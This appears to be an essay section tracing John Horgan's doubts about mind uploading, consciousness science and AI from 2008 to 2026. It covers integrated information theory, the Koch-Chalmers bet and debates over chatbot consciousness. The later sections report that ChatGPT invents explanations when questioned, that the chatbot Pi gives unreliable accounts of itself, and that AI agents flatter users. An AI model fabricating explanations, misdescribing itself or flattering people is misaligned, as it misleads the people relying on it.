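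Enthusiasts reasoned that a brain with a quadrillion synapses (the junctions between neurons), each handling about 10 spikes a second, performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. In 2008 IBM's Blue Gene/P could in principle reach 3 quadrillion. Horgan agreed that computers would soon overtake the brain on this measure, and some already had by March 2016, when he updated the article as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. But he objected that speed would not help anyone copy a mind if they didn't know how spikes carry information.

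The oldest candidate is a rate code. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger. In a temporal code, the timing of the spikes matters as well as their rate. Horgan's example used two sequences, 010101 and 100011, in which 1 stands for a spike. Each contains three spikes, so only a temporal code can distinguish them. Six time slots allow only seven spike counts but 64 patterns, so a brain that uses timing could convey far more with the same number of neurons.

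*IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Thinking as a Hobby, praised this explanation but disputed Horgan's suggestion that temporal codes are used especially for higher functions such as decision-making. Barn owls use tiny differences in spike timing to locate sounds. Researchers understand fairly well how they do it, which also counts against the idea that neural codes are hopelessly obscure.

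Koch, whom Horgan consulted again, doubted that the brain uses a single code. He said that hearing and smell seem to use different codes, and that brains may develop new ones as needed. He and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried had also found neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton. This finding partly revived the idea of the "grandmother cell", which Crick and Koch had dismissed in 1990.

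The neurobiologist Steven Rose imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in a brain. Rose argued that recording his brain as he watched a red bus would not reveal what he felt, because his response depended on his whole history, including a childhood incident in which a bus nearly hit him. Horgan's boldest conclusion, which he drew from this argument, was that each psyche is "irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable" and far too complicated to move to another medium.

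That doesn't follow. Rose's argument is about reading a mind, but an uploader only needs to copy one, as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner cannot read. If the incident with the bus still affects Rose, it must have left a trace in his brain or body, and a complete enough copy would include that trace. Smigrodzki (2016) argued along these lines in *sciam blog article*, an email to a futurist mailing list. He thought the main obstacle to uploading was the lack of any way to scan a whole brain synapse by synapse, and he expected the rest to be "relatively smooth sailing". That was too optimistic, because someone would still have to know which physical details to record, and Rose suspected that hormones and genes matter as well as spikes.

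### Machines that do not copy brains

Horgan's argument is much weaker against artificial intelligence in general, because an engineer can build a capable machine without copying a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point to Horgan in a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He did not expect the first strong AI to use algorithms taken from neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds.

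One of Horgan's examples supports Yudkowsky. In the 2008 article, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, conceded that computers could not tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. Within about five years, neural networks were learning to do it from labelled photographs, although nobody had deciphered the neural code.

People who took consciousness as seriously as Horgan did often disagreed with him about machines. Koch and Tononi (2008), in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, expected that people would eventually create artificial consciousness, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios imagined. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier paper, Chalmers defended taking seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. This was consistent with his concern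 about consciousness, because designing a better machine is a function, and he had never doubted that a physical system could perform any function a person can.

### The quarrel with Kurzweil

Horgan's favourite target was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who took supplements in the hope of living until technology could make him immortal. In his 2009 essay "Science Cult", Horgan admitted that he enjoyed the thought of an IQ of 1,000 but worried that clever people were taking Kurzweil's fantasies seriously. Carl Zimmer later quoted the essay in Scientific American. Horgan criticised Kurzweil again in June 2010 in *Singularity Schtick*, a post for the magazine's website.

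Kurzweil had claimed that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding more complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, doctors had seen little of the promised benefit.

The two men were partly arguing about different things. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits. Describing a quadrillion synapses would take at least a quadrillion bits, which is 2.5 million times as many. The genome therefore cannot specify every connection, and much of an adult brain's detail must come from growth and experience. The genome's small size doesn't make it easier to upload a particular person, because the upload would have to capture the detail that makes them who they are.

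Smigrodzki suggested that the cortex runs a fairly simple inherited learning process, which would be encouraging for someone who wants to build a machine that learns. He compared it to AlphaGo, a program whose algorithm is much shorter to describe than the system that results from millions of games of Go. But the economist Robin Hanson, in the exchange Smigrodzki was answering, had pointed out that even 100 megabytes of tangled code could take a very long time to understand.

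Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his predictions or was just selling books and health supplements. In both versions of the neural-code article, he called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and a distraction from problems such as poverty and climate change. When he asked Yudkowsky what was wrong with this view, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people.

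Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how much each improvement to an AI helps it find the next one. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find another *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last and intelligence rises rapidly. If *k* is one half, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first, and growth tapers off. Nobody knew the value of *k*, and the hopes of Kurzweil's admirers were not evidence of its value. Yudkowsky added that ignorance is no reason to be confident that something is far away, which also applies to Horgan's neural-code argument.

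### Koch and integrated information theory

By 2016 Horgan's hopes for a science of consciousness had faded again. On 29 April he gave an evening talk at the Tucson conference, with Chalmers and Hameroff in the audience. He had submitted a vague abstract so that Hameroff would approve it, then changed the title to "Scientific Regress and the Mind-Body Problem". He argued that it was a bad sign that there were more theories than ever. In *Dispatch from the Desert of Consciousness Research, Part 3*, he compares them to the many treatments for a disease that none of them really cures.

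His main example was Koch, who had mocked Chalmers's information proposal in 1994 but now championed integrated information theory, a related but far more detailed idea. Giulio Tononi devised the theory in the early 2000s. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form an irreducible causal whole, and it measures this with a quantity called phi.

In a simplified version of the measure, phi is the predictive information lost when the connections between a system's parts are cut and replaced with random input. In a system of two units, for example, each unit might be on or off and copy the other's last state at every tick of a clock. Anyone who knows the present state of both units can predict their next state exactly, which gives two bits of information. After the cut, the present state no longer helps to predict the next one, so both bits are lost. If each unit had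 copied only itself, the cut would have lost nothing and phi would be zero, although the pair would store just as much information. A larger system can be cut in many ways, and phi is the smallest loss from any of these cuts.

In his chapter on Koch, Horgan describes a two-day workshop on the theory at New York University in 2015. Koch's best evidence there came from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. It seems to be less internally connected than other regions, and so to have lower phi, and people can suffer damage to it without much effect on their consciousness. This fits the theory, but it also fits other theories if the cerebellum isn't among the neural correlates of consciousness.

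Other consequences are harder to accept. Koch had written in 2009 that even a proton has a tiny amount of phi. To explain why a brain has one mind and not billions, the theory adds a rule called exclusion: only the system with the highest phi is conscious, and it suppresses any consciousness in its parts. Under this rule, if the members of a workshop communicated so intensely that the group's phi exceeded each member's, the group would become conscious and the members would become zombies, with no conscious experience of their own.

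A computer scientist at the workshop raised the best-known objection, that very simple two-dimensional systems can have more phi than a human brain. In a square grid of identical switches, each connected to its neighbours, dividing the grid in half cuts a line of connections that gets longer as the grid grows. A big enough grid could therefore have more phi than a brain while doing nothing intelligent. Horgan concluded that a compact-disc player could be much more conscious than we are.

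Most people will find that absurd, and it is a good reason to doubt the theory. But Horgan is in an odd position to raise this objection, because if the solipsism problem is as serious as he says, he cannot know that the disc player has no experience. The objection works only if we may reason from cases we are sure of to cases we are unsure of, and that would also allow some reasoning about machines.

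Horgan also objected that the theory assumes what it should explain. Its supporters say that matter didn't have to produce mind because mind was there from the start. He compared this to explaining the origin of life by saying that the big bang was a little bit alive. But biologists can describe how living things arose from nonliving matter. Nobody has a comparable account for consciousness, and panpsychists think that is because there was no such transition.

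Horgan's evidence that the whole field was regressing is thin. The Tucson conference was always hospitable to fringe ideas, and he gives no count of the talks in his write-up. Koch had not entirely given up his standards. He emailed Horgan that morning to say that quantum effects were "very unlikely" to play a major role in consciousness, and he was still looking for neural correlates. A fairer description is that the field had failed to converge. Horgan ended up close to mysterianism, but he allowed that integrated information theory might work out or that someone might decipher the neural code.

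### The 2020 column

From 2010 to 2022 Horgan wrote hundreds of opinion pieces for *Scientific American*'s website, according to *About John Horgan*. On 4 December 2020 he published *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, in which he says he began as a believer in AI. In 1984 he had edited an article by the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth, who predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When Horgan tracked him down in 1998 to ask how the prediction had turned out, Hayes-Roth laughed and told Horgan he had "a mean streak".

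Much of the column is about exaggerated claims about AI. Researchers had criticised a Google Health paper on breast-cancer diagnosis for withholding its methods and code, and a review had found that only 15 per cent of AI studies shared their code. The analyst Jeffrey Funk had looked at 40 AI start-ups and judged many of them less valuable than the hype suggested. Horgan mentioned GPT-3, a program that could write fluent prose, mainly as something that had frightened a newspaper columnist. He concluded that machines would never equal human intelligence, adding, "That's my guess, and my hope."

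The unpublished code and disappointing start-up cited in the column are reasons to distrust a particular result and not to invest in a particular company, but nothing in the column supports "never". Koch had drawn the opposite lesson a year earlier in *Proust among the Machines* (2019), where he wrote that early programs for translation, speech and games were clumsy and easy to belittle, but that computers then improved relentlessly until people stopped laughing at them.

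Horgan had three reasons for doubting AI, and they do not support one another as much as he implies. The failed forecasts of Minsky, Hayes-Roth and others are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weak evidence about methods nobody had yet tried at scale. In another post, *Artificial brains are imminent… not!*, Horgan explicitly links these forecasts to the neural code, arguing that brains may use many changing codes and that there is no reason to believe the old prophecies now. He also connected the code to consciousness, writing in 2016 that whoever cracked it might solve the mind-body problem.

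Horgan never spells out a link between consciousness and the limits of machine intelligence. He comes closest in the 2020 column, where he says he became an AI doubter as he realised that our minds "remain as mysterious as ever". If he means that nobody can explain experience, his doubt about machines does not follow, since in 1999 he had imagined computers that chat like old friends while people argue over whether they feel anything. He may instead mean that nobody knows how brains produce intelligence, but that repeats his argument about the neural code, and Yudkowsky's aeroplane comparison is an answer to it.

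## Consciousness research and chatbots, 2023 to 2026

In June 1998, in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch had less than three years left to win the bet when Horgan predicted in 2020 that machines would never equal human intelligence.

By 2017 neither man could remember the exact terms. The Swedish journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers a few hours after the bet. He found the interview cassette in a box at home and published the terms in New Scientist (2018). The signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", and Chalmers thought they had said fewer than ten. An intrinsic property is one that belongs to the neuron itself, such as its firing pattern or the genes that regulate its neurotransmitters.

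Those terms suited Koch in 1998, when he hoped to find a special kind of neuron, but not 20 years later, when he had adopted integrated information theory. He proposed that the "hot zone" at the back of the cortex might qualify because of how its neurons are connected. Chalmers replied that phi is a property of a network, not of particular neurons, and questioned whether the hot zone was a small set. Koch conceded that there was probably no "magical" property in some special group of cells.

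Koch conceded the bet to Chalmers on 23 June 2023 at New York University, during the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Horgan was in the audience and reported on it for Scientific American in *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*. He wrote that Koch lost because the two men had agreed that the evidence must be "clear", and it plainly was not. But under the taped terms, Koch could have lost even with clear evidence, if the signature of consciousness had turned out to be a pattern across a large network. Koch offered to repeat the bet for another 25 years, by which time he will be 91. Chalmers accepted, saying that he hoped to lose but suspected he would win.

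Koch lost a bet about finding a neural correlate of consciousness. Chalmers had told Snaprud that finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation, so Koch's loss doesn't show that the hard problem is insoluble. Chalmers thought that artificial intelligence might find the explanation one day. He said that if there is a rational reason why consciousness exists, perhaps an unconscious system could work it out.

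Horgan left the meeting thinking that the field was "more fractious and chaotic than ever". Speakers had discussed the consciousness of spiders and plants, and one poster presented an explanation of consciousness based on relativity. But quantum theories of consciousness were missing, which suggests that the field had become less chaotic in one respect. Chalmers told him they were too fringy for this conference. In Tucson in 1994, about a quarter of the talks were in sessions on quantum theory or on processes inside cells. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hameroff's meetings were always more welcoming to such ideas, but at least one large group of researchers had stopped taking quantum theories seriously.

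### A test of two theories

On the evening the bet was settled, researchers also presented the first results of an experiment meant to reduce the number of theories. The Templeton World Charity Foundation had paid for a series of "adversarial collaborations", in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. This one tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that neither won outright.

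According to global workspace theory, information from the senses competes for attention, and a person becomes conscious of the winning information only when it is broadcast across the brain. Many of the theory's supporters think that neurons at the front of the cortex do much of the broadcasting, whereas supporters of integrated information theory associate consciousness with the back.

The Cogitate Consortium published the full results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people. Some lay in MRI scanners, which show fairly precisely where activity occurs. Others sat under magnetic sensors, which are better at showing when it occurs. A smaller group were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

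The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for a few target images, so brain activity during the other images could not simply reflect a button press. The macaque experiment that Crick and Koch had relied on in 1990 had left that possibility open.

The different durations mattered because the theories disagree about timing. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will keep carrying information about a face for as long as the person sees it. Global workspace theory predicts a short burst at the front when the face appears and another when it disappears, with little in between. Integrated information theory also predicts lasting synchronized firing among areas at the back, while global workspace theory predicts brief synchronized firing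 between front and back.

To find out what information an area carried, the researchers trained a program to guess from the recordings what the person was looking at. If it beat chance on recordings it had not been trained on, the area carried that information. Both theories had some success:

| | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Some visual areas kept responding for as long as the image stayed | No lasting synchrony among areas at the back |
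| Global workspace theory | The front carried information about the kind of image, and synchronised with visual areas | No general burst when the image disappeared; little information at the front about some visible features |

The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters can reply that the electrodes may have missed the synchrony, since they sample only a few places in the brain. The missing burst is harder to attribute to the recordings, because the same methods detected activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared.

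But the participants could see every image clearly, so nobody could compare the brain's responses to faces people saw and faces they missed. A brain area might carry information about a face without contributing to the experience of seeing it. The researchers also didn't calculate phi, which nobody can do for a whole human brain. In September 2023, more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and complained, among other things, that the experiment tested predictions only loosely connected to the theory's core. That complaint is reasonable, but "pseudoscience" is too strong for a theory whose supporters had just put some predictions to the test and seen one fail.

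Horgan has become gloomier since. In 2024 he still described himself as a mysterian in a cheerful sense, writing in *The Consciousness Salon* that people would never find a single, final solution to the mind-body problem and were therefore free to keep inventing new ones (Horgan, 2024). Two years later he told the podcast publisher Flux (2026) that the field showed "anti-progress", with an explosion of competing theories that he considered really bad. He is right that the field hasn't converged, but "anti-progress" goes too far. Supporters of two leading theories had named results that would count against them, and some of those results had come in, whereas Koch had objected in 1994 that no result could count against Chalmers's idea about the thermostat.

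### Larson on ChatGPT

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could chat like an old friend. Horgan, who teaches at the Stevens Institute of Technology, wanted an assessment without hype, so he invited Erik Larson to speak there. Larson had founded two AI companies and written *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023), Horgan summarises Larson's argument with evident approval but adds little of his own.

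Larson had long believed that a program would need abduction, or reasoning from an observation to its most probable cause, to handle language well. If the street is wet, it has probably rained, but a water tanker may have spilled or children may have been playing with water guns. To choose between these explanations, a program needs a model of how the world works. ChatGPT had instead learned by induction, from patterns in a huge amount of text. Larson admitted that it had solved problems he'd predicted nobody would solve soon.

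Larson still thought ChatGPT probably would not lead to machines with general common sense. It sometimes invented causal links between unrelated events, and it made up explanations when people questioned its answers. Larson accepted that humans make mistakes too, but he objected that nobody could predict which questions would produce nonsense. He considered this flaw "fatal" for any crucial task, and blamed it on the program's lack of a world model to check strange answers against.

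ChatGPT was unreliable, which was a good reason not to trust it with anything important but weaker evidence that it lacked a world model. Its training adjusts billions of numerical settings until it predicts text well, and it may have to represent something about the world to do that. It does not, as Horgan's summary suggests, look up similar sentences in a database. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board. The experiment shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a world model, a possibility Larson's argument needs to rule out. It doesn't show that ChatGPT understood wet streets, because Othello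 is much simpler than the real world.

Some of Larson's other criticisms soon became outdated. He said ChatGPT was nearly useless for current events because its data stopped in January 2022, but he told Horgan after the talk that Microsoft had just connected it to a search engine. He still makes the general argument. In *After AI* (Larson, 2026), he describes a newer book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, as an attempt to show what current systems can do and where human intelligence is still needed.

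### Pi and "ChatGPT-Me"

Horgan also talked to a chatbot, Pi, at the urging of his friend Robert Wright, a writer who was more impressed by the technology than he was. *Can a Chatbot Be Aware That It's Not Aware?* (Horgan, 2023) includes excerpts from several of these conversations. Pi told him that it understood moods as concepts but did not feel them, and that it could not even wish to. Horgan was struck by this "awareness of its lack of awareness", though he added that we can never be sure whether a machine is sentient.

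Pi's denials are weak evidence about whether it has feelings, because a company can train a chatbot either to deny having them or to claim them. Pi's statements about how it worked were also unreliable. It told Horgan that it learned from conversations with people like him, but two months later it introduced itself as if they had never met.

Horgan asked Pi why physicists use both linear algebra and differential equations in quantum mechanics. Pi answered that the first describes the general behaviour of quantum systems and the second the behaviour of particles at a particular time or place. That is misleading, because the two are largely different ways of writing the same theory, and physicists choose whichever makes a problem easier. Horgan told Pi it was better at explaining these things than the human experts he knew. The exchange illustrates Larson's worry better than any example in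 the talk, because the answer was fluent and Horgan, who needed it, couldn't see what was wrong with it.

A month later, in *Free Will and ChatGPT-Me*, Horgan (2023) applied the criticism of chatbots to himself. He repeated Larson's view that ChatGPT merely responds to a prompt based on past examples, then asked whether he was any different, since he too turned prompts into predictable columns based on his experience. His program ran on brain cells rather than silicon, but he didn't think that mattered ("so what?"). He had recently argued that writing is a good example of free will, and now he feared that he had no more free will than ChatGPT.

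The column is partly a joke, but the comparison has a consequence that Horgan does not draw. If "it responds to prompts on the basis of past examples" showed that ChatGPT understands nothing, it would show the same about Horgan, who obviously understands what he writes. So the description can't settle whether ChatGPT understands anything. It also doesn't settle whether Horgan has free will, since his past might influence what he writes through the deliberation that he counts as free. The idea of a mind that could run equally well on silicon is also hard to reconcile with his 2008 claim that a psyche is too complicated to move to another medium.

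### Results without understanding

Horgan had been worrying about machines and mathematics since at least 1993, when he asked in "The Death of Proof", an article for *Scientific American*, whether the great mathematicians of the next century would be made of silicon. He returned to the question in July 2023 in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (Horgan, 2023), which begins with the difficulty of checking proofs by hand. Mathematicians sometimes accept a proof because they trust its author and methods, and by then they had spent a decade arguing over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory.

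Once someone translates a proof into a formal language, a program such as Lean can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the translation states the theorem correctly, nobody has to trust the author. But nobody has to understand the proof either, which troubled Horgan. He cited the mathematician Michael Harris, who sees mathematics as a free, creative activity and fears that such tools will encourage people to treat it as a product.

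To explain the worry, Horgan used the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a manual. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the manual's rules for matching strings of characters to pass back sensible answers. Searle argued that the man understands neither the questions nor the answers, and that the same is true of a computer running a program.

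A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room, including the manual, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the manual and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics say this just puts the whole system inside the man's head. Neither side has persuaded the other, but they disagree about understanding, not ability. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are good, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at mathematics.

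Horgan extended the argument by comparing the man in the room not only to the machine but also to the scientists and mathematicians who rely on it. The comparison holds for someone who accepts a machine's theorem without reading the proof, but not for someone who studies the proof and learns from it, because the man in the room can't learn from answers he can't read.

In November 2026, a proof found with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and these now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone finds the new proof illuminating.

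Two months earlier, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, with Terence Tao as its first-named author. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. The proxy used to work well, since a person who solved a famous problem generally had to develop new ideas and could explain them to others. AI can produce a solution without anyone going through that process. Horgan had much the same worry in 2023, and AI's achievements since then have not resolved it.

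### "I still loathe it"

Horgan became more critical of AI as the systems improved. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, published in February, Horgan (2026) admitted that he had not foreseen ChatGPT or expected the public to embrace it so fast. He doubted that AI would lead to "genuine scientific breakthroughs", such as cures for cancer and schizophrenia or solutions to the cosmic mysteries. He also called it catastrophic for serious intellectual inquiry. He wrote that almost all of his students used it almost all the time, and that some of the papers they wrote with its help described their fear of relying on it too much.

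The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November refuted the doubt about breakthroughs in mathematics, unless a "genuine" breakthrough must give people understanding as well as a proof. His fear about students is a separate matter, and better AI could make it worse by giving students less reason to struggle with hard problems. But what students tell their teacher is weak evidence that they are learning less. In the Flux interview he said "I hate AI" but conceded that he was poorly equipped to argue about it because he was trying to avoid it.

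He then began to study AI. In June he published a column about trying to learn the mathematics behind it, and on 18 July he published *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It* (Horgan, 2026). It opens with his visit to the Nevada Test Site in 1985, the day before a nuclear test. He hated nuclear weapons and thought the research should stop, yet the technical details entranced him. His list of columns, *About Cross-Check*, includes the later pieces "Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life" in September and "Does AI Get Horny?" in October.

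### Whether anyone could tell

*AI’s Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* (Olson, 2026) describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and came to believe it was conscious. He had been moved by its comments on his unpublished novel. Olson thought Dawkins had been less rigorous than usual. Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many sensitive critiques of novels, so it would probably produce such comments whether or not it felt anything.

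In *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, Samuel Hammond (2026) argued at more length that Claude and ChatGPT have subjective experiences. He first noted that humans are "agency detection machines", which is a reason to be careful with impressions like Dawkins's. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' organisation, went further, concluding that output alone can never distinguish consciousness from a good simulation and that we therefore need to know how the system works.

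Some researchers think that tests of that kind are possible. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including Chalmers, set out a method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They take scientific theories of human consciousness, work out what each implies about how a conscious system must process information, and look for those features in an AI, so a chatbot cannot pass merely by talking movingly about its feelings. For global workspace theory, for example, they would look for specialised modules that compete for a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts the winning content to all of them. The more such indicators a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious.

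The method is only as reliable as the theories behind it, though. It assumes that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness. Under integrated information theory, it is not, because phi depends on the physical circuits rather than the program, and the theory's supporters think that conventional computer chips have very little phi. An AI with a proper workspace could therefore count as conscious under global workspace theory but not under integrated information theory. The 2025 experiment tested these two theories against each other but did not settle which is right.

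Koch's hope for a consciousness meter faces a related difficulty. He told New Scientist in 2018 that researchers might detect consciousness in unresponsive patients by sending magnetic pulses into the brain. Researchers can calibrate such a device on healthy people, who can report what they experienced and who lose consciousness under anaesthesia. They can't calibrate it on a machine, because they would first have to know whether the machine was conscious.

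The philosopher Tom McClelland concludes in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness* (2025) that we should not take either side. All our good evidence about consciousness comes from humans and other animals, in which information processing and biology always occur together. We therefore can't tell which of the two matters for consciousness, and a computer may have the information processing without the biology. McClelland thinks this uncertainty will last a long time and may never end. His position sounds like Horgan's, but the grounds differ, because an explanation of why a brain is conscious would reduce McClelland's doubt without solving Horgan's solipsism problem.
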